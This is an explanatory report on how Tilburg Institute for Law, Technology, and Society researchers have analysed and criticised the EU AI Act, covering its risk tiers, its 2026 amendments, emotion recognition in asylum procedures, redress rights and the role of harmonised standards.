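# TILT researchers on the EU AI Act: analysis and critique

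## The institute, the law and the kinds of work considered

The Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) is part of Tilburg Law School at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Its researchers have written about the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, "the AI Act") since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The Act sets duties for those who develop or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Some of the Tilburg work concerns the 2021 draft, and some concerns the law the EU adopted in 2024. The EU amended that law in July 2026, so it matters which version a work discusses.

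### TILT and its researchers

TILT studies how technology and social practice change each other, which its staff call socio-technical change, and how the law should respond. Tilburg University's *Research by TILT* divides the institute's work into three clusters: regulation and governance, fundamental rights and technology, and competition and innovation. TILT's work on AI ranges from automated decisions in public administration to the legal protection of AI-based inventions.

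Linnet Taylor works on data justice, an approach that judges data governance by its fairness, whose interests it represents and the public goods it creates. From 2018 to 2023 Taylor led the Global Data Justice project, funded by the European Research Council. According to Tilburg University, the team did fieldwork on how people experience the growing use of data in social policy, and on whether existing legal systems reflect their understanding of the risks and benefits. Taylor became Professor of International Data Governance at TILT in 2021. The International Institute of Social Studies, part of Erasmus University, announced in *Appointment of Professor Linnet Taylor as Chair in Global Digital Politics* that Taylor would move there from September 2026, so Taylor is no longer a Tilburg professor.

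Irene Kamara and Kees Stuurman specialise in standards and certification. Kamara, an associate professor at TILT, wrote a doctoral thesis on how standardisation interacts with the right to data protection and, according to Tilburg University, sits on a technical committee of NEN, the Dutch standards body. Stuurman chairs a programme council at NEN and, according to the university, published a working paper with Eric Lachaud in November 2021 proposing a label for AI systems. Stuurman's farewell seminar at TILT, in June 2022, was on access and expertise in European standard-setting and appears in Tilburg University's *Standardization*. Both researchers know standard-setting from the inside, which may also incline them to look for remedies there.

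Bart van der Sloot, an associate professor at TILT, works on privacy and big data. He trained in law and philosophy and edits the *European Data Protection Law Review*, according to *Bart van der Sloot* from the privacy conference CPDP. Marco Bassini joined Tilburg in 2023 and is Assistant Professor of Fundamental Rights and Artificial Intelligence at TILT, according to MediaLaws' *Marco Bassini*. He comments on the law and has also helped apply it, since the Commission's AI Office chose him as one of the experts to draw up a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to the University of Fribourg's *Prof. Dr. Marco Bassini*.

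*The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025), which Sabrina Kutscher wrote as a PhD researcher at TILT, examines the dynamics to expect among regulators as the law takes effect. Ronald Leenes discussed the draft law in a talk to the Dutch association for AI and robot law on 11 June 2021, seven weeks after the Commission published it. Leenes was at TILT at the time, according to Tilburg University's *Regulatory theory and regulation of AI*.

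The criticisms of the AI Act in all seven are those of the people who signed them, not of the institute. The institute does take a position on data governance in general. Tilburg University presents TILT as promoting a model that represents many perspectives instead of one that serves the largest technology companies and their home states.

### How the Act works

The Act rests on four levels of risk, for which the European Commission gives examples. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It allows high-risk systems, for instance software that sorts job applications, if they meet a list of requirements:

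- a system for assessing and reducing risks
- good-quality data, to limit discriminatory results
- automatic logs and detailed documentation
- clear information for the organisation that uses the system
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Act imposes a lighter transparency duty for chatbots, requiring that people know they are dealing with a machine. It adds no new duties for spam filters, which fall into the lowest risk level along with what the Commission says is the vast majority of AI systems in the EU.

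Most duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. For example, a software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, the employer who buys it is a deployer, and the job applicant is neither. Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check of how the system may affect the people it concerns.

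This division of labour comes from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislator states requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies set out the technical details in harmonised standards. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. Once the product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it and order corrections.

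An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The first group covers AI that serves as a safety component in goods under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if those goods need a third-party assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts. These uses are unfamiliar territory for the product-safety model, because the harm is often an unfair decision rather than an injury. The model also relies heavily on the provider's own judgment, since only biometric systems among the Annex III uses can require a notified body, and providers of the others assess their own systems.

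The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, because a model that can do many things can't be ranked by the risk of a single use. Their providers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. Providers of the most capable or widely used models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce those risks. The AI Office supervises these models directly and can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines.

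### From the 2021 proposal to the Digital Omnibus

In October 2020, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, EU leaders asked the Commission for a "clear, objective definition of high-risk" AI systems. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, where ministers of the member states sit, settled its position in December 2022. Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated in 2023, in talks known as trilogues, and reached a deal on 9 December after a three-day session. During these negotiations they added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not have. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

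Most of the Act's duties were to apply only some time after it entered into force. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. These rules needed harmonised standards, but CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies responsible, missed the August 2025 deadline. The European Commission argued that the delay jeopardised the start of the high-risk rules, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a further reason in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law: member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act requires.

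The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the changes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions; duties on AI literacy (staff knowledge of AI) |
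| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; EU governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
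| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models all apply, and authorities can enforce them. The requirements for high-risk systems and the fundamental rights impact assessment do not yet apply, because that part of the Act was postponed. Much of the Tilburg criticism concerns these postponed provisions.

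The postponement also affects which systems the rules will cover. Under the amended Article 111, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 can therefore stay outside the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

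Other amendments loosen or rearrange duties. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. They must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. A deployer may reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, a check required by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in its fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The AI Office gains sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

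The law also widens an exception for sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Providers of high-risk systems could already process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, may now do so too.

Parliament and Council did not accept everything in the Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU reports that they restored the strict necessity test for this use of sensitive data and the duty to register systems that fall within an Annex III area but that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. Without this duty, outsiders would have had little way of knowing when a provider considered a system exempt. The new ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, was also added during the negotiations.

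### What the three kinds of work can show

The Tilburg publications on the Act use different methods, so they can establish different things. The 2022 study for the European Parliament is a policy study, in which researchers examine whether a draft law would serve a set of values. This way, researchers can find a missing safeguard while legislators still have time to add it. But the conclusions depend on the choice of values, so a reader who ranks innovation above representation may accept every observation about the text and still reject the recommendations.

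Legal analysis works from the wording of the law. A lawyer can show that a text permits something, omits something or conflicts with another law, and anyone can check the argument against the articles. Kamara's and Stuurman's work on standards and labels is of this kind, and Kutscher's article mostly is too, though a forecast of how regulators will behave needs more than the wording to support it. The method's weakness is that its findings can become outdated when the text changes. An objection to an article of the 2021 draft may have stopped applying in 2024, or started applying again in 2026.

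Researchers who study a technology first describe what it can do and how people are likely to use it, then ask whether the law fits those uses. TILT's study of deepfakes, published in January 2022, took this approach. It can reveal harms that a classification by risk overlooks. However, any errors in the forecasts carry over into the conclusions, and generative AI has changed a great deal since early 2022.

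None of this work measures the Act's effects. Measuring them would require comparing outcomes with and without the rules, such as how often recruitment software rejects qualified minority applicants or how many people obtain a remedy after a wrong decision. This comparison is not yet possible for high-risk systems because the duties covering them have not begun. General enforcement of the rules that already apply began four months ago.

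### AI4POL

One Tilburg project, AI4POL ("Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulators and Policy Makers"), does have effectiveness as its stated subject. It runs from January 2025 to December 2027 with about 3 million euros from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Jens Prüfer leads the project. He directs the Tilburg Law and Economics Center, a different institute from TILT, according to *Large-scale study on the effectiveness of European AI legislation* in the university newspaper, Univers. Tilburg University names partners in Munich, Rome and East Anglia, along with the research organisations Centerdata and Visionary Analytics.

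*Univers* presented the project as a response to how little is known about whether EU technology laws support citizens as intended. The official description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, puts more emphasis on building tools. The team plans to explore how regulators can use data science and AI to monitor and enforce the AI Act and related laws, mainly in financial services. It intends to develop a language model that translates legal jargon into plain words and a browser plug-in that lets people report how well they understand the laws. It will also study how to regulate trustworthy AI in finance, for example in credit scoring and automated investment advice. The project also includes an "AI Threat Index", an early-warning system for high-risk AI in autocratic states, with China and Russia as pilot cases.

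These tools could help a regulator detect violations, and the plug-in might provide evidence on whether citizens understand their rights. Testing whether the Act reduces harm would need a different design, one that compares outcomes before and after the rules or between comparable groups, and the published objectives do not include one. The project's public descriptions also report no findings on the Act so far. In *AI4POL* (2025), the IEAI, the project's Munich partner and an institute for AI ethics, still described the tools and frameworks as things the project would deliver.

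The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. AI4POL ends on 31 December 2027, so the project will have less than a month to observe those duties in force.

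## A policy study of the 2021 draft: risk, rights and complaints

In *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked what good governance of data and AI would look like and how far the EU's draft laws in these areas achieved it. The four Tilburg researchers, who included Siddharth de Souza and Linnet Taylor, all belonged to Taylor's Global Data Justice project. They wrote the study for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology and completed the manuscript in June 2022, while Parliament and Council were still discussing the AI Act. They were due to present it to the panel that September, according to Boucher (2022), in *STOA study on data governance through a data justice perspective*. About seven of the study's 67 pages concern the AI Act. The views are the authors' own, not the Parliament's.

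### Four benchmarks and a test case

The authors start from a theory of data justice that Taylor published in 2017. It holds that people should control how visible data makes them, should be free to decide whether to adopt a technology, and should not have to protect themselves against systems they cannot see. From this the authors derive four benchmarks, each a set of questions to ask of a law:

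- Public infrastructure and public goods: do the benefits go mainly to the public, and does the law protect services such as education, welfare and the courts?
- Inclusiveness: does the law protect non-citizens, and people who are less able to claim their rights?
- Contestability and accountability: can people object, refuse and obtain redress?
- Global responsibility: does the law take account of its influence on countries outside the EU?

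They then compare the draft with these benchmarks, using legal texts and criticism that other lawyers had already published, but no new evidence from AI systems in use. They rely most on the benchmark of contestability and accountability, which figures in all six criticisms of the AI Act, whereas public goods come up only in the proposed remedies.

Lopez Solano and colleagues return several times to the use of emotion detection on migrants. An asylum authority might, for example, use software that analyses an applicant's face and voice during the interview and flags signs of deception. The researchers distinguish between people who agree to a measure because they think it serves the public and people who agree because they have no alternative. The Commission had argued that disclosing emotion recognition "allows persons to make informed choices or step back from a given situation". An asylum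 seeker who steps back may lose the chance of protection, so the researchers consider such consent forced.

The study makes the same argument about recruitment and exams. But the draft already classed both emotion detection by asylum authorities and AI for evaluating job candidates as high-risk, so disclosure was not meant to be the only safeguard for either.

### A product with one purpose

The first criticism is credited to Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, Edwards (2022) objected that the draft treated AI like a dishwasher, placing most duties on the manufacturer before the sale. That makes sense for a dishwasher, because its manufacturer knows best how to make it safe. But a developer can license one facial recognition system to identify war victims, to police a city and to supervise school exams, and the risks differ each time.

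Several parties may also help make and supply an AI system. In Edwards's example, an academic publishes a training method, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into a paid service, and a government department buys the service. The system may become high-risk only at the last step. By then the department may have no access to the model or its training data, and the first provider can say it never intended a high-risk use.

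Lopez Solano and colleagues add that companies may exploit the delay by releasing a technology, waiting for protests and then asking for rules that accommodate a product already on the market. The researchers therefore wanted checks at the design and procurement stages, and a way to complain about deployers throughout a system's life. The draft required providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, but this does not replace a way for outsiders to object.

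The 2024 text partly answers this criticism. Under Article 25, anyone who gives an existing system, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An asylum authority that instructed a general-purpose system to judge applicants' emotions from video would therefore take on those duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI sets out the help the original provider owes: documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The authority would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them, which is the problem Edwards described.

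### Systems without a scientific basis

Lopez Solano and colleagues also object that the draft did not distinguish systems that have scientific support from "fake AI". Their main example is emotion detection, which they argue cannot work reliably because it rests on discredited theories about what faces reveal. They support this with other people's accounts of the science, citing a 2020 feature in *Nature* by Douglas Heaven and a paper by Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson on AI that infers character or emotion from appearance.

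Their legal argument is that grading such a system by risk makes it look legitimate. The law deals with how dangerous the system is and what precautions would make it acceptable, but not with whether it does what its seller claims. They call the result an accountability paradox, because people who challenge the system's accuracy or transparency appear to accept that it measures something. An asylum seeker might show that the software misreads people from a particular region. The provider could retrain it until the error rates were equal, but there would still be no reason to believe that lies can be detected from a face. The researchers recommend that the EU define emotion recognition as pseudoscience and ban it in all areas.

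The EU adopted a much narrower ban. Article 5 of the 2024 Act prohibits AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This covers some of the situations named in the study, such as students taking an exam, but not asylum interviews. Annex III classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it remains legal, and separately lists polygraphs and similar tools that migration authorities use.

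The lawmakers' reasons make this boundary hard to defend. In recital 44 they acknowledge serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, and they justify the ban by pointing to the imbalance of power at work and in education. An asylum seeker depends on the interviewing authority at least as much as an employee depends on an employer.

The 2026 amendments did not extend the ban to migration, but they gave emotion recognition its own code, AIB 0203, in a new list of the AI systems that assessment bodies can apply to certify. This is a concrete case of the fear expressed in the study, since a certificate may reassure buyers even if the underlying theory is wrong. An assessor could in principle refuse to certify a system that does not work, but only if the requirements include validity.

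Until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the asylum seeker's main specific protection under the Act is Article 50, which requires deployers to tell people that they are using emotion recognition on them, except for some uses against crime. The policy study describes this disclosure as inadequate.

### Complaints and redress

The 2021 draft gave people no way to complain about an AI system that had harmed them. Individuals and interest groups could not bring cases under it or challenge a regulator's decision, so harm would come to light mainly through reports from the companies and authorities responsible. Edwards had made the same objection four months earlier and compared the draft with the GDPR, under which complaints from users and activists have mattered as much to enforcement as regulators have. Lopez Solano and colleagues add that some decisions leave people unable to complain.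 If software contributes to a wrong refusal of asylum, the authorities may deport the applicant before anyone examines the software.

Article 85 of the 2024 Act fills part of this gap. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, so a refugee charity could complain even if the applicant is afraid to or has left the country. The article has applied since August 2026, and its wording is unchanged in the amended text that *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The Digital Omnibus on AI also allows the AI Office to act on complaints about the systems it supervises.

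But Article 85 requires the authority only to take complaints into account in its market surveillance and to handle them under its own procedures. It does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation, and it does not suspend a deportation. The authors also found that the draft lacked a right to challenge a regulator's decision, and Article 85 does not create one.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused asylum seeker could use this explanation in an appeal, unless EU or national law provides an exception. The right itself has not been postponed,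 but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Finding out about the system may be the harder problem. The Act requires high-risk systems for migration and asylum to be registered in a non-public section of the EU database, so an applicant's lawyer cannot look up which software the authority uses and would depend on disclosure during the case.

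### Risk and vulnerability

The fourth criticism is that the draft defined neither risk nor vulnerability clearly. Risk depends on how people use a system, which can change after the provider has classified it. Lopez Solano and colleagues report that "sectoral authorities" had called the draft's categories arbitrary, but the source they cite is Health Action International, an advocacy organisation, not a regulator. Edwards argues more fully that the lists of banned and high-risk systems were political compromises, because the draft gave no criteria for them that a court could review. For example, the Council had proposed adding insurance and digital infrastructure to the high-risk list without explaining why it chose these over emotion recognition.

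The study found that the draft mixed three ideas of vulnerability. Some people were vulnerable because of age or disability, some because a designer set out to manipulate them, and some because they depended on an authority, as asylum seekers do. The GDPR makes these distinctions differently, so regulators would have to apply two approaches to problems that often overlap. The study also credits Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars outside TILT, with the point that the draft ignored cumulative harm. Their *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had examined the draft's provisions in detail.

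Lopez Solano and colleagues propose three categories instead:

| Category | Who may be vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Children, elderly people and groups with a history of discrimination |
| Foreseeable from the system's design or use | The public where police use facial recognition; low-income groups where authorities use anti-fraud software |
| Emergent | Anyone whom an algorithm places in a disadvantaged group, for example in credit rating |

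An asylum seeker could belong to all three categories. The applicant may be a child, depends on an authority that has chosen to use the software, and may share a facial habit that the software associates with lying. The scheme is therefore more useful for finding the sources of vulnerability than for sorting people. The third category could include anyone, and the study does not specify which legal duties should follow from each category.

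The 2024 Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. It has no general definition of vulnerability, but Article 5 extends the draft's ban on certain systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability to include those due to a person's social or economic situation. Annex III still lists high-risk uses without a general test of what makes a use high-risk. Article 7 sets criteria for adding to the list, including imbalances of power, but these do not explain why the original uses were chosen.

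### Assessing rights before use

The draft's stated aims included protecting fundamental rights, but it did not require anyone to specifically assess the effects on those rights before using a system. Lopez Solano and colleagues credit this criticism to Edwards and to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. Edwards counted 80 mentions of risks to fundamental rights in the proposal, but only three articles in the chapter on requirements for high-risk systems referred to such rights. Edwards wanted a prior assessment for all AI systems within the Act's scope, with the participation of the people affected.

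The Tilburg researchers recommend human rights impact assessments. They cite a Canadian proposal that would assess hiring algorithms against the rights to work, equality, privacy, free expression and free association together. They also want internationally agreed procedures, because European companies can sell systems abroad without EU guidance on possible rights violations there.

Article 27 now requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from some deployers of high-risk systems in Annex III. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are outside it. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

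- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm it may do them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Edwards and others had also asked for a prior assessment, so the article's adoption does not show that the Tilburg study influenced lawmakers.

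An asylum authority is a public body, so it would have to carry out this assessment and consider in writing what happens to an applicant whom the software wrongly flags. But Article 27 does not require it to consult asylum seekers. The article also does not state that the authority must abandon the system if the risks are serious, so it could describe the danger accurately and still use the system.

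The assessment also comes late because the postponement covers it. For software that is on the market before the duties begin, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI calls for a questionnaire template from the AI Office. The template should save work, but it may encourage authorities to fill in boxes instead of asking whether they should use the system at all.

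### Collective and environmental harm

The last criticism concerns harm that individual rights do not capture well. An algorithm can disadvantage people through a consumer profile that happens to be common among those with low incomes or a particular ethnic background, and discrimination law may not protect that profile. Lopez Solano and colleagues credit this example to Edwards. For the wider idea of group harm, they cite *Group Privacy* (2017), which Taylor edited with Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot. They also include environmental damage from large computing facilities in this criticism.

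In the asylum example, the software might rate applicants from one region as evasive because people there tend to avoid eye contact with officials. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so no one would notice the pattern without comparing many cases. The study therefore recommends collective claims, and local or sectoral bodies that would gather complaints and pass them on to regulators.

The 2024 Act includes some of this. Article 27 requires deployers to identify affected groups as well as individuals. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body could use this power to look for the regional pattern. The Act also allows representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many people, but the directive that governs them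 protects consumers, and an asylum seeker facing a state authority is not one. This supports the study's objection that a product-based law misdescribes many of the people it affects.

Lawmakers did less about environmental harm. Providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption, and the Act provides for standards and voluntary codes on resource use. The requirements for high-risk systems do not limit environmental damage.

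### The case for product rules and graded risk

In the recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lawmakers defend the product-safety approach on two grounds. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and different national laws would have made it harder to sell systems across the EU. The Act is also meant to complement existing law, so rights under data protection, employment and consumer law remain in force. Its documentation and record-keeping requirements should make those rights easier to use.

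This answers part of the criticism about complaints. A refused applicant can still appeal under asylum law, and the software's logs might provide evidence. But this does not help applicants who never learn that the authority used AI, and the authors point out that most people harmed by AI do not know it was involved. Their point also supports the product model, because complaints are a weak safeguard when people cannot see what harmed them, and duties before sale can protect people who never complain. Keeping a system off the market would have helped an asylum seeker who has already been deported more than a better complaints office would.

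The defence of fixed risk lists is that they create certainty. Edwards reports the Commission's argument that providers need only check whether their system is on the list, rather than judge its risk themselves. Providers who judged the risk themselves might underestimate it. Edwards accepts that assessing every AI system in advance would be costly, especially for deployers, and would create uncertainty for investors. But she considers public trust and protection from harm important enough to justify a heavier burden.

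The 2024 Act weakened the Commission's argument, because Article 6 lets providers exempt a system in a listed area if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so software that evaluates each asylum seeker's emotions probably would not qualify.

Grading also directs effort to the uses where mistakes matter most. A spam filter does not need the same scrutiny as software used in asylum interviews, and the study does not show otherwise. Its strongest objection is that grading comes too early if nobody has established that the system works. Lopez Solano and colleagues attribute this problem to the product-safety model, which in their view covers whether a system is safe but not whether it does what its seller claims. But EU law on medical devices is also product law, and it requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence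 that a device performs as intended. A similar rule for emotion detection would require the provider to show that faces and voices reveal deception before an asylum authority could buy the software.

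## Legal analysis: standards, labels and enforcement

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their training data to be representative, but it does not set an error rate or explain how to measure representativeness. European standards bodies are writing these details into harmonised standards, which most providers will probably follow. Irene Kamara studies how standards like these, written by private organisations, come to have legal force. Other Tilburg lawyers have looked at the systems that the high-risk requirements do not cover, and at who will hold power once the Act applies in full.

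### How a standard gains legal effect

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Annex III lists this use as high-risk, so from December 2027 the company must show, among other things, that it trained the software on suitable data. A harmonised standard would tell it how. Kamara described the procedure in a lecture, *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (2025). Applied to AI, it works like this:

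1. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and in 2025 it amended the request to fit the final Act.
2. The standards bodies accept or refuse. If they accept, they are bound to do the work. CEN and CENELEC accepted.
3. Experts write a draft in a technical committee, in this case Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. Commission officials may attend but not vote.
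4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard fulfils the request and reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's reference, but not its text, in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, providers who follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that their products meet the requirements the standard covers.

Suppose the finished standard on data describes how to check whether the training data include enough older applicants. If the company follows it, an authority that suspects a problem with the data has to rebut the presumption of conformity. The presumption would not extend to human oversight, which a different standard covers. The company may instead use its own methods, but then it must show that they satisfy the Act. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell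 (2024) consider this so much harder that companies have almost no choice but to follow the standards if they want to stay competitive.

The European Commission can refuse a standard but not rewrite it. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the request and the law. To catch problems early, seven Commission officials are observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

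Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. These specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, which Article 40 covers. When CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which gave the standards bodies more time. Kamara wrote the chapter on Articles 40 and 41 for *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a commentary edited by Mantelero, Fuster and colleagues (2026).

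### The unfinished AI standards

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that the AI standards were still in development, so the Official Journal did not yet cite any of them. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps produce for JTC 21, described the main drafts that month:

| Draft | Subject | Position in February 2026 |
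|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Failed its vote; 1,288 comments to resolve |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | With the Commission before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission before public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under revision; due at the Commission by 15 June |
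| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | Under revision; due at the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | In public enquiry |

Too few national members were in favour of the quality-management draft, and they represented too small a share of the population. The drafts on bias and data matter most to the recruitment company, and they were the furthest behind. Even if JTC 21 met its June target, the public enquiry, the vote, the Commission's assessment and publication would have to fit into less than 18 months before the duties begin. The company would also need time to retest its software.

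International standards are not a ready substitute. According to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 44 standards by July 2026. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt it, but not as a harmonised standard, so a company certified under it would gain no presumption of conformity. Kamara cautions more generally that ISO and IEC do not write their standards with EU laws in mind, so the terms and scope differ and some legal duties are missing.

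### What standards contribute

Kamara's lecture was about standards in general, with most examples from cybersecurity. She drew on her book *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (2025) to explain what standards add to a law. Standards can define a law's concepts and interpret its principles. They help organisations in different countries and sectors apply the law the same way, and they give supervisory authorities a benchmark. They also turn legal requirements into technical controls that an auditor can check.

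The book is about data protection, but the same needs arise with AI. An authority cannot test whether training data are representative until someone decides which groups to count and how large a gap is acceptable. These are also choices about whom to protect, and Kamara warns that technical expertise and "good practices" are far from neutral. She writes that standards are "developed by and for the market players", so she urges caution when lawmakers rely on them.

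Gornet and Maxwell, of Télécom Paris, go further and argue that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because a violation depends on context and a court has to judge it. The recruitment software might pass a test for bias between men and women and still unlawfully disadvantage a disabled applicant with a gap in their work history. Gornet and Maxwell still think standards can help spread good practice. On this view, following the standard would be evidence of care but would not prove that the software respects applicants' rights.

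### When a voluntary standard binds

EU law defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Kamara uses the *Fra.bo* case to show how a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice. Fra.bo made copper fittings and wanted to sell them in Germany. DVGW, a private German association, wrote the technical rules for such fittings and certified products against them. DVGW introduced a 3,000-hour test while Fra.bo's application was under way, refused results from a laboratory it had not accredited, and rejected the product.

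German law presumed that fittings with a DVGW certificate complied with national rules. Manufacturers could in theory use other experts, but this route was costly and had no formal procedure. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice found that DVGW effectively had the power to regulate entry to the German market. DVGW therefore had to respect the free movement of goods, even though it was a private association that Germany did not control.

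The comparison with AI has limits. DVGW applied its own rules, not a harmonised standard, and no other body could certify the fittings. The recruitment company will assess its own software, so no association can block the sale in the same way. The company would instead be under pressure to follow the standard because of the cost of proving compliance by other means.

In *James Elliott* (2016), a building's floors were damaged because a construction material contained more sulphur than the harmonised standard allowed. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, since the presumption of conformity depends on it and the Commission initiates and monitors its development. But the standard did not bind the national court in the contract dispute between the two companies. By the same reasoning, if an employer sued the recruitment company over faulty software, the judge could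 use other evidence to decide whether the software met the contract.

### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them, which is hard to reconcile with the standards being part of the law. Two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed this, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. Kamara explains that nobody can challenge a presumption of conformity without seeing the standard it is based on.

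In September 2024 the Commission decided to grant requests for access to standards, including some that belong to ISO and IEC. The two organisations asked the General Court to annul the decision in case T-631/24. They argue that no overriding public interest exists, that the Commission should have consulted them and that it owed them compensation for the loss of their intellectual property. The case was still pending when Kamara gave her lecture in November 2025.

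The case could affect AI directly, because ISO and IEC lead the work on one of the logging standards. If they win, a rejected job applicant's lawyer who wants to check whether the recruitment software kept the required records may have to buy the standard first.

### Review, liability and representation

Kamara is concerned more broadly that standards have gained legal importance without matching safeguards. She lists judicial review among the missing safeguards. *James Elliott* qualifies this, because the Court accepted that it could interpret a harmonised standard, but interpreting a poor standard does not remove it. She also points out that standards bodies are not liable when a problematic standard makes a product defective. If the method in the data standard overlooked older applicants, a rejected applicant might have a claim against the company or the employer, but not against the standards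 body.

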